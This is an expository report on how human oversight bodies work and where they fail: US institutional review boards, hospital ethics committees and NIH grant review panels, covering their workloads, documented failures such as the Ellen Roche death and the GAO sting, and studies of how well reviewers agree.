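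A two-and-a-half-hour meeting of fifteen members takes 37.5 hours of their combined time. Three boards of five could divide the protocols among them and discuss each one for three times as long in the same total time. But each small board would cover fewer fields of medicine, and expertise was already scarce. The inspector general reported that many boards lacked the scientific knowledge to assess advanced work such as gene testing, and that consultants were expensive and slowed reviews. In a 1995 survey of 172 university boards, a quarter gave their members no training.

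More recent figures suggest that many boards have lighter loads than the ones the inspector general visited. In *Challenges of Conducting Risk‐Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials* (2025), a survey mainly of IRB chairs at medical schools, 52 percent said their board reviewed fewer than 100 new protocols a year, and 19 percent said 200 or more. A board that took 18 new studies at each of 24 meetings would review 432. The 1998 visits were to some of the country's most heavily funded research centers, so the comparison doesn't show that loads have fallen. Some boards still lack expertise in the research they review. In the survey, 21 percent of the boards that reviewed neurology trials had no member with expertise in neurological diseases.

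### What boards talk about

For *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule* (2012), Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues recorded 20 board meetings at ten leading academic medical centers between 2006 and 2009. They read each application and noted which applicable Common Rule criteria it didn't adequately address, then checked the transcripts to see whether the board had raised them.

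| Criterion | Reviews in which the board needed to discuss it | Reviews in which nobody mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Fair selection of subjects | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Risks compared with benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Monitoring of data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Minimizing risks | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Protection of vulnerable groups | 55 | 7 (13%) |
| Informed consent | 104 | 2 (2%) |

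Boards discussed consent in nearly every review, and in 88 percent they questioned it or asked for changes. Yet in more than half of the reviews where the comparison of risks and benefits needed discussion, nobody mentioned it. A member may have weighed the risks silently and found them acceptable, but if nobody speaks, colleagues can't correct a mistaken judgment, and the meeting adds little to what one reviewer could do alone.

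Lack of time can't fully explain this pattern, because the boards found time for consent forms. They probably focused on the forms partly because any member can improve the wording, while judging a drug's risks takes specialized knowledge. Federal inspectors also check that the forms contain the required elements, which gives boards another reason to focus on them.

In *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, Lidz described the discussions as thoughtful and serious but incomplete. He suggested that staff could check privacy protections against a list so that members had more time for safety and risk. This would not add to members' hours, and language models might also help with the checking.

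### After approval

An IRB must review riskier studies at least once a year after they begin, approve changes to them and consider reports of unexpected harm. The inspector general found in 1998 that boards gave this continuing review low priority and often left it until the end of meetings. At one two-and-a-half-hour meeting, the board approved several annual reviews and amendments in the final 15 minutes. One member described reading the summaries during the meeting to see whether a patient had died, and generally asking no questions if none had.

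Boards had little independent information about ongoing research. Officials at the six centers said their boards had seldom visited a research site in the past year, and very few boards watched researchers obtain consent or asked subjects about their experience. One board received about 200 adverse-event reports a month, but such reports lacked the context needed to tell whether a trial had become more dangerous. Large trials often had separate committees that monitored their data, but these committees rarely communicated with the boards.

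Continuing review thus depended mainly on researchers to raise the alarm about their own work. An earlier inquiry by the inspector general into trials of four medical devices showed how this can fail. In one trial, researchers implanted a device in three times as many people as the IRB had approved. Another continued for six weeks after the IRB had suspended it.

### The death of Ellen Roche

In 2001, researchers at the Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore had healthy volunteers inhale hexamethonium, a drug the FDA had never approved for inhalation, to study how deep breaths relax the airways. The third volunteer to receive it was Ellen Roche, a 24-year-old technician at Johns Hopkins. She died on June 2, a month after taking part (Rangus, 2001, *Human-subject research is well-scrutinized*).

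In July, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees IRBs for HHS, sent a team to Baltimore that interviewed 21 board members and examined the files of more than 60 protocols. In its letter to Johns Hopkins, OHRP (2001) noted that routine database searches and recent textbooks would have shown a link between hexamethonium and lung damage. The researchers and the Bayview IRB had failed to obtain this literature before the board approved the study. The board also hadn't asked for animal data on the toxicity of inhaled hexamethonium, and it didn't know that the researchers had bought a laboratory chemical labeled as not for use as a drug. The consent form called hexamethonium a "medication" and omitted the danger to the lungs.

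Federal rules required the full board to review the study at a meeting, but it never did. This was normal at Johns Hopkins, where the boards did not individually present or discuss most new protocols at a full meeting. The School of Medicine's two boards had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings. OHRP suspected that the boards had too much work and too few staff, and it advised that the amount of research warranted more than two.

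However, that advice concerned the School of Medicine's boards, and the Bayview board had approved Roche's study. The letter therefore doesn't establish that overload caused the approval. An extra hour might well have prevented the approval, but only if a member had used it to look beyond the researchers' own papers.

Other failures came after approval. The first volunteer to inhale hexamethonium had a cough, shortness of breath and reduced lung function for eight days. The researchers didn't promptly report this to the IRB, and they gave the drug to more volunteers before the symptoms had cleared. They also changed the drug solution and the delivery equipment without the board's approval. A better initial review might have stopped the experiment, but it couldn't have caught these later failures.

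OHRP suspended federally funded human research at Johns Hopkins on July 19. The suspension affected 2,400 studies with at least 15,000 participants, according to California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*. OHRP lifted the suspension three days later, after Johns Hopkins promised to train all board members and staff and to add a third board on its main medical campus, bringing the total to four. If the boards shared those 2,400 studies equally, the fourth would cut each board's load from 800 studies to 600. A board that met 50 times a year would still have to recheck 12 existing studies at each meeting, in addition to reviewing new ones.

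In October, OHRP assessed how the boards had worked in the weeks after the suspension. It praised the Bayview board for the quality of its reviews, although one reviewer there had come to a meeting without reading an updated protocol. The School of Medicine's boards had met on at least eight of the last eleven days of July, but judging by the minutes, the chairs dominated many discussions. One board approved a study after the lead researcher told members that they didn't have the whole protocol. Another approved cancer trials with no cancer specialist present, although the chair and another member said they wanted one.

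These meetings took place in an emergency, so they are poor evidence of how the larger system worked later. They do show that a board can meet far more often and still lack documents and expertise. Many other institutions besides Johns Hopkins also had such problems. Relias Media's *Common compliance problems* reported that OHRP and its predecessor sent compliance letters to 155 institutions between October 1998 and June 2002, and that only 13 received no citations. Regulators often write such letters because they already suspect a problem, so these figures don't give the failure rate for all IRBs.

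### A fictitious device

It is hard to learn how often boards miss dangerous studies, because nobody has a complete list of them. GAO got around this by making up a plan for one. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz 2009) describes how GAO investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical license, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of products that pose a significant risk. The investigators sent the plan to three independent IRBs, which have no tie to the institutions that do the research and usually charge for reviews.

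One board approved the study unanimously after asking for minor edits, such as simplifying the consent form to a fifth-grade reading level. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely stated that the FDA had cleared the device for sale, and the board accepted this as a reason not to assess the risk further. A search of the FDA's public database would have found no such clearance.

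The other two boards asked harder questions. One noticed a reference to animal tests and asked for the results, and the other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. The investigators lacked the expertise to invent convincing answers, so they withdrew. A member of one of these boards later said that the study was the riskiest he had seen at that board and that the board had voted unanimously to reject it. But none of the three boards questioned the forged license.

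ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identified the board that approved the study as Coast IRB, in Colorado. Coast said it had relied on its members' professional credentials and soon announced that it would close.

Three boards are too few to estimate how often IRBs make such mistakes. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, one failure in three would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 1 to 91 percent, and its investigators instead picked boards that asked for less paperwork at the start. The test is better evidence about what good review requires. Two part-time boards exposed the study by asking for documents behind the applicant's claims, which takes little of a board's time. The board that failed had also held a full meeting and read the consent form closely enough to ask for simpler language.

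GAO also set up a fictitious IRB and advertised fast approvals. A real company sent it a protocol for research involving invasive surgery, and five others inquired about its services. Some applicants evidently want quick approval, and a company that can choose its board can avoid the careful ones. The 1998 report had already noted that commercial sponsors shopped for boards. Independent boards often finished an initial review in little more than a week, while academic centers rarely did so within a month.

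### One board for many hospitals

When a trial runs at 50 hospitals, 50 local boards may each review the same protocol. *A Central Institutional Review Board for Multi-Institutional Trials*, an early proposal to replace this arrangement, argued that the repeated reviews took up members' time and added little to patients' safety. Since 2020, most federally funded studies at more than one American institution have had to use a single IRB.

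Central review could greatly increase the attention each trial receives. If 50 boards each spend half an hour discussing a protocol, they use 25 hours of meeting time. A central board could discuss it for five hours, ten times as long as any local board, and still save 20 hours. It could also recruit specialists whom a small hospital lacks. But its mistakes would reach all 50 hospitals. Under the old system of local review, a careful board could keep a bad study out of its own hospital and might alert the others.

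The shift has also helped make commercial boards more important. In GAO's data, independent boards reviewed 25 percent of clinical research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021. The number of these boards fell over the same period, as private equity firms bought and merged them. Independent boards can pay for staff and expertise, but they depend on fees from the companies whose studies they judge. University boards also have a conflict of interest, because research brings their institutions money and prestige.

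Little is known about which kind of board protects subjects better. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers asked to observe meetings or interview members at the four largest commercial boards that handled multi-site studies, and all four refused.

### Who checks the boards

Federal agencies inspect only a small share of the boards they oversee each year. In 2021, about 2,300 IRBs were active in the United States. The Office for Human Research Protections had three or four people in its compliance division and aimed to make three or four routine inspections a year. At four a year, it would need about 410 years to visit each of the 1,641 organizations whose boards it oversaw. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, which covered roughly 13 percent of organizations each year.

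FDA inspectors examine no more than three protocols per inspection, while OHRP reads documents from 30 to 50 studies and observes a board meeting. Only 4 percent of the FDA's inspections found problems serious enough for official action, but 52 percent of OHRP's routine inspections found that the board had broken a rule. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the FDA's measure counts only serious violations and OHRP made just 29 routine inspections in 12 years. Still, one would expect such a gap if brief inspections miss much of what thorough ones find.

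Inspectors mostly check whether boards follow procedure. Neither agency had assessed how well IRBs protect people, according to GAO, and researchers had no validated way to measure it. Measuring it is hard partly because a subject's safety also depends on the researchers, the sponsor and the hospital. If nobody gets hurt, the board may have done its job or may have been lucky. Academic research has concentrated on what is easier to count. Of the 198 papers in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (2015), 74 percent assessed administrative processes and only seven studied research participants.

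Progress since 2023 has been slow. HHS met with experts on how to measure IRBs' effectiveness but adopted no new method. The FDA calculated that inspecting every IRB once every five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, three times its current number. It decided instead to inspect independent boards at least once every five years and to set no fixed schedule for the rest. In December 2025, HHS told GAO that staff cuts were holding back OHRP's plans to improve how it chooses which boards to inspect.

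### Do boards work by deterrence?

Defenders of IRBs can argue that expecting a review affects researchers more than the review itself. A researcher who expects questions may add safeguards or abandon a dangerous idea before writing an application. The board would then find few serious problems and approve almost everything. But a board that read nothing would also approve almost everything, so a high approval rate, as with company boards, doesn't show whether an IRB is deterring dangerous research or is useless.

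History gives the argument some support. In 1966 the physician Henry Beecher described 22 American medical studies with highly questionable ethics. Few researchers today would submit a plan to leave syphilis untreated, and the need to explain such a plan to a board is probably one reason. But medical training, law and public attitudes have changed too, so IRBs don't explain the whole change. GAO's test is a more direct example, because the investigators gave up when two boards asked for evidence. The deterrent was good questions, though, since the third board's light review didn't deter the investigators.

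Many applications discussed at the recorded meetings had gaps in areas a board must consider, even though researchers knew a board would review them. Of the 104 applications that Lidz and colleagues studied, 59 didn't deal adequately with monitoring data for safety. Half excluded groups of potential subjects without an explicit justification, according to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*. Boards often failed to raise these two issues, so researchers had little reason to prepare for them. Applications might have been worse without review, but anticipating a board's questions clearly didn't lead researchers to submit complete ones.

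The boards did improve many studies during review. They often asked for changes to the research design as well as to consent forms. Approval rates don't show this benefit, because they count a study that a board made safer the same as one it approved without reading. But the benefit comes from members' attention to the particular study, so it can't justify reviewing studies less closely.

Deterrence is weakest after approval, when researchers can depart from the plan with little risk that the board will notice. OHRP found a culture of respect for the IRB process among researchers at Johns Hopkins, but the hexamethonium team still changed its methods without approval and didn't promptly report the first volunteer's symptoms. Researchers who respect a board may still fail to tell it what it needs to know. Reviews that seem petty may also weaken that respect. *The Ethics Police?*, an article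 on how IRB members see their power, notes that researchers who feel unfairly treated may be more likely to feel justified in avoiding the rules.

A better test of deterrence would vary the chance of close scrutiny. Institutions could tell randomly chosen research teams to expect a site visit, then compare their applications, unapproved changes and reports of harm with those of other teams. If the warned teams did better, a few unpredictable inspections might protect more people than more time spent on the wording of consent forms.

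## Hospital ethics committees

A hospital ethics committee advises on disputed cases, such as whether to keep treating a dying patient when the family and the doctors disagree. Unlike an IRB, which gets a list of studies and can stop any of them, it usually has no list of cases and no veto. Its members hear of a case only when someone asks them for help, which makes these committees an unusually pure form of alarm oversight.

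### What the committees do

In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled in the case of Karen Ann Quinlan, an unconscious young woman whose father wanted doctors to turn off her ventilator. According to *It's Worth What You Can Sell It for*, a survey of how hospitals employ ethicists, the ruling directed hospitals to set up committees that could resolve such cases before they reached the courts. In 1992 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, began to require a "mechanism" for handling such cases. The 2023 wording in the Joint Commission's *Requirement for addressing ethical issues* calls for a process open to staff, patients and families. It sets no minimum for staffing or training, so hospitals have little reason to pay for either. In *The Joint Commission's updated ethics standards spark debate*, McLeod-Sordjan says that doctors and nurses therefore do ethics work as an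 "add-on" to their clinical jobs.

Besides advising on cases, the committees teach staff and work on hospital policy. Danis, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals*, found that 77 percent of ethics programs were responsible for educating all staff and about three-quarters led reviews of existing policies. Policy work gives a committee some influence over cases that nobody brings to it. For example, a rule on who may decide for an unconscious patient without relatives applies whether or not anyone consults the committee.

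In most hospitals a small team, rather than the full committee, handles each case. About a quarter of the people who do this work are physicians and nearly a quarter are nurses. Most of the rest are social workers, chaplains and administrators, and only 2 percent are professional ethicists. The team usually reads the patient's record and talks to the staff, and often to the patient or family. On average, teams recommend one course of action in 46 percent of cases and a range of acceptable ones in 50 percent. The doctors, the patient and the family still make the decision.

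### How many cases arrive

Ellen Fox, a physician and ethics consultant, has led two surveys of ethics consultation in American general hospitals, each with a random sample of 600. The first, published in 2007 with data from 1999 and 2000, found that the median ethics service handled three cases a year. In *Strategies to Improve Health Care Ethics Consultation* (2016), Fox pointed out that academic bioethicists can easily misjudge what is typical because they tend to work in large teaching hospitals, some of which handle up to 300 cases a year.

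*Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021) reports the second survey, which collected data in 2017 and 2018. The median hospital still handled three cases a year, but the estimated national total had almost doubled, from 35,000 cases a year to 68,000. Nearly all the growth came from hospitals with at least 400 beds, which make up a tenth of all hospitals.

| Hospital beds | Median cases, 2000 | Median cases, 2018 | Average cases, 2018 | Average hours a week on all ethics work |
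|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–99 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| 100–199 | 3 | 4 | 15.8 | 19.8 |
| 200–299 | 6 | 6 | 16.7 | 50.8 |
| 300–399 | 10 | 14 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
| 400–499 | 12 | 26.5 | 65.0 | 76.3 |
| 500 or more | 15 | 32 | 74.5 | 104.0 |

The case numbers cover only hospitals that have an ethics service, and the hours, from Danis and colleagues, are the combined total for everyone who does ethics work. About 45 percent of hospitals with fewer than 100 beds had no service or handled no case in the year. Benchmarking data from 2024 in Health Care Ethics USA show a wider gap, with less than one case a year in the smallest hospitals and almost 160 in those with more than 500 beds. A different mix of hospitals may explain part of the increase.

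The hours in the table set an upper limit on the time each case can receive. In the smallest hospitals, 5.6 hours a week comes to about 290 hours a year, or 170 per case. In the largest, the limit is about 73 hours per case. The true figures must be much lower, because these hours also cover teaching and policy, and because the survey counted anyone who gave less than an hour a week as giving half an hour. Even if only a tenth of the time went to cases, each would get between 7 and 17 hours. At the research centers that the inspector general visited in 1998, a board of fifteen could give a new study about two hours of its members' combined meeting time.

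Ethics teams need skill as well as time, and a team that sees one case a year gets almost no practice. Only 8 percent of the people who handled cases had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics, and 41 percent had learned the work without formal supervision. The share of services with a formal process for evaluating their own work fell from 28 percent to 19 percent between the surveys. None of the hospitals with fewer than 100 beds had such a process, compared with half of the major teaching hospitals.

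Large hospitals have the opposite problem. The number of people handling cases nationally fell slightly while the number of cases doubled, and in hospitals with 400 or more beds, consultants working alone now handle nearly half the cases. This saves hours but loses the second opinion a committee provides. Only 32 percent of respondents in the largest hospitals thought the service had enough money, compared with 71 percent in the smallest. Fox explained in *Survey* (2021) that many small hospitals provide no funding and see no problem with this, because there is so little to do.

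### What a consultation changes

Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues published the best-known test of ethics consultation in 2003. Their randomized trial included 551 intensive-care patients at seven hospitals. Each case involved a conflict over the patient's treatment, and the researchers offered a consultation in about half of them. The consultant reviewed the medical facts, the patient's known or likely wishes, and the relevant law and hospital policy, then helped the people involved to agree or to work through their disagreement.

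The consultations changed how long the dying patients received intensive treatment but not how many patients died, as Nanavaty reports in *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*.

| Average days, for patients who died before discharge | Consultation offered | No consultation offered |
|---|---|---|
| In the hospital | 8.66 | 11.62 |
| In intensive care | 6.42 | 7.86 |
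| On a ventilator | 6.52 | 8.22 |
| Receiving artificial nutrition or hydration | 7.36 | 8.38 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the one for nutrition and hydration was not. Staff and the relatives who made decisions for patients were satisfied with the consultations and did not feel that the consultant had pushed them into a decision.

The death rate was unchanged. It should have risen if consultants had shortened stays by talking families into giving up on patients who would have recovered. A trial of this size could miss a small increase, but a large one is unlikely. The trial is therefore good evidence that advisers without a veto can affect what happens to patients. It is harder to say whether the change was an improvement. Schneiderman and colleagues described the avoided treatment as probably nonbeneficial because the patients died anyway, but doctors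 could not have known for certain at the time that they would.

Some specialists remained unconvinced, including the physician Howard Brody, who is quoted in Bioethics Today's *AJOB article at center of focus on hospital ethics consultation* as saying, "If ethics committees were a drug, they would not be approved." Later research hasn't fully resolved such doubts. For example, *Clinical ethics consultations*, a review of reported outcomes, includes studies with conflicting results on whether consultations save money.

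The trial also enrolled patients whose conflicts had already been identified, so it measured what an adviser can do about a known conflict but not how many conflicts never reach an adviser in ordinary practice.

### Why cases do not arrive

Every hospital in the 2017–2018 survey let anyone involved in a case ask for a consultation, and hardly any required the doctor's permission. The remaining obstacles are mostly informal. In *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests*, Cederquist, LaBuzetta and colleagues (2021) asked about them at the University of California San Diego's hospitals, which have 808 beds. Five clinicians there take week-long turns as ethics consultant, and staff can page them at any hour. They handle about 115 cases a year, or roughly two a week.

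Among respondents who had never requested a consultation, a third of physicians and a quarter of nurses didn't know the service existed, and 31 percent of nurses didn't know how to contact it. This surprised the consultants, who thought they were well known. Most of the respondents had worked there for more than five years.

Rank was another obstacle, mainly for nurses. Of the nurses who had never called, 17 percent gave as a reason that the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, would not agree, compared with 3 percent of physicians. One nurse wrote that "Ethics is powerless in the face of powerful surgeons". Nurses were also less likely than physicians to believe the medical team had followed the consultant's advice (73 percent versus 93 percent), so some may have concluded that calling would lose them goodwill and achieve nothing.

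Notification rules probably make this worse. In 55 percent of hospitals nationally, the service must tell the attending physician before a consultation begins. A nurse there can request one without the doctor's permission, but the doctor will know about it. Worry about a superior finding out may also deter employees from taking concerns to an AI developer's safety committee. Patients and families have less to fear from a senior doctor, but they seldom raise the concerns that staff keep to themselves. In 56 percent of hospitals, they never request a consultation.

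There is less evidence that people call too late. One respondent in San Diego wrote, "We will exhaust all other options before going to Ethics." In an earlier survey covered by American Medical News (2008), a significant minority of doctors thought that consultations took too much time and could make matters worse. People who think this way will tend to wait until a dispute is serious, when relatives and staff have stopped trusting each other and the patient may have little time left. But nobody in these studies counted how many cases arrived too late for advice to help.

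The San Diego percentages are also uncertain, because only 5.5 to 10 percent of each profession's members replied. People interested in ethics were probably more likely to reply, so ignorance of the service may be more common among the rest. National results suggest that the problem is widespread. When Danis and colleagues asked hospitals about their greatest challenge, half of the responding hospitals with fewer than 100 beds named underuse.

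Few calls could also mean little need. In San Diego, 41 percent of the physicians who had never requested a consultation said they had never felt they needed one. *Specific Trends in Pediatric Ethical Decision-Making* counted 74 consultations in 18 years at a 365-bed children's hospital in Ohio, about four a year. *Why Are There So Few Ethics Consults in Children's Hospitals?* argues that hospitals deal with many ethical questions in other ways, and that ethicists should spend their time setting up regular staff discussions of them.

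The number of consultations seems to depend heavily on the size of the ethics staff, not on need alone. Fox and Duke, in a companion article also titled *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (2021), found that the number of full-time ethics staff predicted the number of cases better than the hospital's size, location or teaching role. *Making more protected time for clinical ethics work* describes an analysis of 104 children's hospitals that linked paid hours for ethics to more consultations. In *Relevance of clinical ethics support services in specialized outpatient palliative care teams*, 41 percent of hospices with a trained ethics consultant on the team reported six or more consultations a year, compared with 23 percent of those without one.

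Hospitals with many disputes may hire more ethicists, so these figures don't prove that having more ethicists brings in more cases. Some of the additional cases also may not have needed a consultation. An ethicist could check for missed cases more directly by reading a random sample of patient records and counting the serious conflicts that nobody had reported. Until hospitals do this, a committee with three cases a year can't tell whether it is seeing most of the hospital's disputes or only those that a confident senior doctor chose to share.

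### Looking for cases

Some ethicists practice proactive consultation, in which they visit wards, join doctors' rounds or automatically review certain patients' cases without waiting for a call. This moves them from alarm oversight toward patrol oversight. An ethicist on a ward can notice a problem the medical team hasn't recognized and raise it before anyone has taken sides.

The version that takes the least effort is a regular visit. *Two Approaches of 'Proactive Consultation'* describes a hospital where the ethics team has visited most departments monthly for four years to ask staff whether anything worries them. At first the usual answer was "nothing in particular". The team had relied mainly on ward managers to bring up cases, but now a designated nurse in each department collects them from colleagues. Staff don't have to decide beforehand whether a problem counts as ethical, which removes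 one reason for keeping quiet. But the visits still depend on staff being willing to answer, and they may be less willing when a manager is listening.

A fixed trigger removes more of that dependence. Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues (2013) studied one in *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU*. An ethicist reviewed a case once the patient had spent five days in intensive care, whether or not anyone had complained. *Do we understand the intervention?* explains that the review included contacting the patient, relatives and staff. The ethicist looked for common sources of conflict, such as a patient who could no longer make decisions, and stepped in if there seemed to be a problem.

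All this takes far more time than waiting for calls. Veeva's *Proactive ethics intervention to improve intensive care unit ICU care*, the registration of Andereck and colleagues' study, gives an enrollment of 386 patients. The study ran for 29 months, so it enrolled about 160 patients a year in one hospital's intensive-care unit. If an ethicist spent three hours on each, the total would be 480 hours a year, slightly more than the median American hospital spends on ethics work of every kind (nine hours a week, or about 470 a year). Joining a two-hour round on a single ward every weekday would take ten hours a week. Monthly visits by three people, each spending two hours per visit, would take only 72 hours a year.

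Much of the extra time would go to patients whose families and doctors agree. The benefits in Schneiderman's trial came from cases already in conflict, so they may not extend to patients picked by length of stay. A hospital with nine hours a week for ethics work could probably fit in monthly visits, but daily rounds would leave no time for teaching, policy and the cases people bring.

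## Grant review panels

Everyone who wants a grant must apply to the panel, whereas a hospital ethics committee has to wait for someone to bring it a case. The panel also has real influence, since funders have usually followed its ranking. Its main problem is the volume of applications. Researchers have tested panels by giving the same applications to different reviewers, which is hard to do with company boards. These tests show how much the judgment of an application depends on which part-time expert reads it.

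### How an NIH panel works

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest funder of biomedical research. In *Emergency Modifications to NIH Peer Review*, Reed (2025) expected it to review nearly 100,000 applications in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. Most go to study sections, which are panels of outside scientists. NIH staff organize the meetings but don't score the applications.

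NIH (2026) describes the procedure in a request for public comment. Staff assign each application to at least three panel members, who write critiques and give it preliminary scores from 1 (best) to 9. The panel normally discusses only the applications whose average preliminary score falls in the top half. Applicants in the lower half still get the written critiques. At the meeting, the assigned reviewers present their views and other members can ask questions. Then every member without a conflict of interest scores the application, including those who weren't assigned to read it, and NIH averages the scores. For many grants it also calculates a percentile, which ranks the application against others that the same panel reviewed. Program staff weigh the scores, critiques and their institute's priorities, and propose which applications to fund.

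In late 2025 NIH cut the share of applications that most panels discuss to the top 30 to 35 percent. It did this to clear a backlog from a 43-day government shutdown, which had forced it to cancel hundreds of meetings. Reed said the change would let nearly all meetings finish within a day. Panels label the middle third of applications "competitive but not discussed", so staff may still fund them. The backlog was supposed to be temporary, but in September NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) extended the measure to the January 2027 round because of the number of new applications. That round already had more than 35,000, above the previous record of 33,640, and some deadlines hadn't yet passed.

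### Three readers and thirty votes

The best figures on reading time come from Britain, where reviewers for two research councils took a median of five hours per application, according to *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*. Professors took four hours and lecturers six. In an older survey of 258 reviewers, *Surveys of current status in biomedical science grant review*, 15 percent spent three hours or less on a proposal, including meetings, while 10 percent spent more than 24. Only 7 percent had protected time at work for reviewing.

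Figures in Reed (2026), *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review*, allow a rough estimate of reviewers' time at NIH. After the shutdown, the agency rescheduled 567 meetings with 18,900 reviewers and more than 30,000 applications, or about 33 reviewers and 53 applications per meeting. With three critiques for each application, a reviewer would write about five, which would take 24 hours at the British rate. If the panel then discussed 18 applications in an eight-hour day, each would get at most 27 minutes. *Teleconference versus Face-to-Face Scientific Peer Review of Grant Application* reported similar times for 65 panels between 2009 and 2012, with yearly averages of 19 to 29 minutes.

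An application therefore gets far more attention than an item at the busy IRBs of 1998, which got 100 seconds. But about 30 of the 33 votes come from members who weren't assigned to the application and mostly haven't read it. Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues (2020), in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, surveyed 671 scientists who had recently served on panels for various funders. In the survey, 79 percent thought the discussions were long enough for unassigned members to score well, but some disagreed in their comments. One wrote that these members didn't have time to read the grants, and that "people just decide which of the assigned reviewers they like more". Fewer than one in ten invited scientists responded, so the 79 percent figure is uncertain.

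Studies of actual scores support the skeptics. Gallo and colleagues cite research showing that unassigned members' scores closely follow those of the assigned reviewers, and that discussion moves only 10 to 13 percent of proposals across the funding line. A 27-minute discussion among 33 people uses about 15 hours of combined time, as much as three careful readings at five hours each. Discussion can correct a reviewer's factual mistake, which a lone reader can't do. But if most of the voters are repeating what the three assigned reviewers told them, their votes add little information.

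### Would other reviewers agree?

In 1981, Cole, Cole and Simon published a study of how much a grant proposal's success depends on who reviews it. They took 150 proposals in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics on which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had recently decided, half of them funded. New reviewers then rated the proposals by mail, with an average of almost four per proposal. The new ratings would have reversed the funding decision in a quarter of cases. Tossing a coin would have reversed half the decisions, so Cole and colleagues concluded that whether a proposal was funded depended about half on its quality and its author, and half on the luck of which reviewers it got.

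Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, thought that this overstated the role of luck. NSF's program directors also read the reviewers' comments, and the proposals they chose from weren't evenly split between good and bad. The new reviewers knew that their ratings wouldn't affect funding. Harnad also argued that "reversals" were just a dramatic way to describe the correlation between the two sets of average ratings, which was between 0.60 and 0.66 in the three fields, where 0 means the ratings are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly.

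Averages of more reviewers agree better, as Harnad pointed out, because individual quirks partly cancel out. If two single reviewers' ratings have a correlation of r, the averages of two separate groups of n reviewers have a correlation of

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The correlations in the 1981 study imply that r was about 0.3. A later study of nine NSF programs, cited in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, found similar values, between 0.18 and 0.37. Values at the Austrian Science Fund were higher, between 0.38 and 0.55. The table uses an r of 0.3 and five hours per reading.

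| Reviewers per application | Correlation with another group of the same size | Reading hours per application |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 15 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 20 |
| 9 | 0.79 | 45 |
| 21 | 0.90 | 105 |

More attention thus makes panels more consistent, but the hours required rise steeply. With 100,000 applications a year, going from three readers per application to nine would take another three million hours, or the full working time of about 1,700 people. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* describes two attempts to find the best balance between consistency and cost. One arrived at five reviewers per application, and the other, for a different funding scheme, at eleven.

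Pier and colleagues (2018) got a much worse result than the NSF studies. They recreated NIH panels with 43 experienced reviewers and 25 real applications, and found almost no agreement in the reviewers' ratings before they met. NIH's published slides about the project (2017) report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Each panel had reached a consensus that an observer could easily have mistaken for accuracy, but a different panel would have reached a different one.

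The sample explains part of this. All 25 applications were good enough to win NIH funding, either at once or after revision. The study therefore asked reviewers to tell good applications from very good ones, and *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton 2018) describes the task in those terms. Measured agreement falls when applications are similar in quality, even if the reviewers are just as careful. Suppose differences in quality account for 30 percent of the variance in scores and reviewers' quirks for 70 percent, so that r is 0.3. If a sample of only good applications has a quarter of the usual variance in quality, r drops to 7.5 / (7.5 + 70), or about 0.1. Pier's result therefore leaves open whether reviewers can recognize a bad application. But NIH funds a small share of the applications it receives, so much of its panels' work is choosing among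 good ones.

Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) studied all 2,705 applications that Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council considered in 2009. They repeatedly redrew the panel members' scores at random to see whether each application would still have been funded. They found that 255 applications (9 percent) were always funded, 1,662 (61 percent) never were, and 788 (29 percent) were funded in some draws but not others. Of the 620 that the council funded, 59 percent missed out in some draws. Some of those would have lost only rarely, so 59 percent isn't the share of grants decided by luck. But the method reuses scores from members of one panel, so it can't capture the differences between panels that Pier and colleagues found.

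Funders may have no easy way to reduce disagreement through their choice of reviewers. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) used 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to examine whether disagreement could be explained by reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, among other factors. Several of these factors made a difference, but most of the effects were small.

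Harnad thought some disagreement was useful, since reviewers with different knowledge notice different things. An average score hides what only one of them noticed. If two reviewers like a proposal and a third has found a fatal flaw, the third's reasons matter more than the average. A body that checks for danger has even more reason to hear out a lone objector than a grant panel does.

### Do the scores predict good research?

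Reviewers who disagree with one another could still, on average, pick the best research. Li and Agha (2015), reproduced in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, examined 137,215 NIH research grants funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, and accounted for the applicants' earlier publications, grants, experience and institutions. Grants with percentile scores about 10 points worse had 15 percent fewer citations and 7 percent fewer publications. The panels evidently learned something from the applications that a list of the applicant's past work couldn't have told them.

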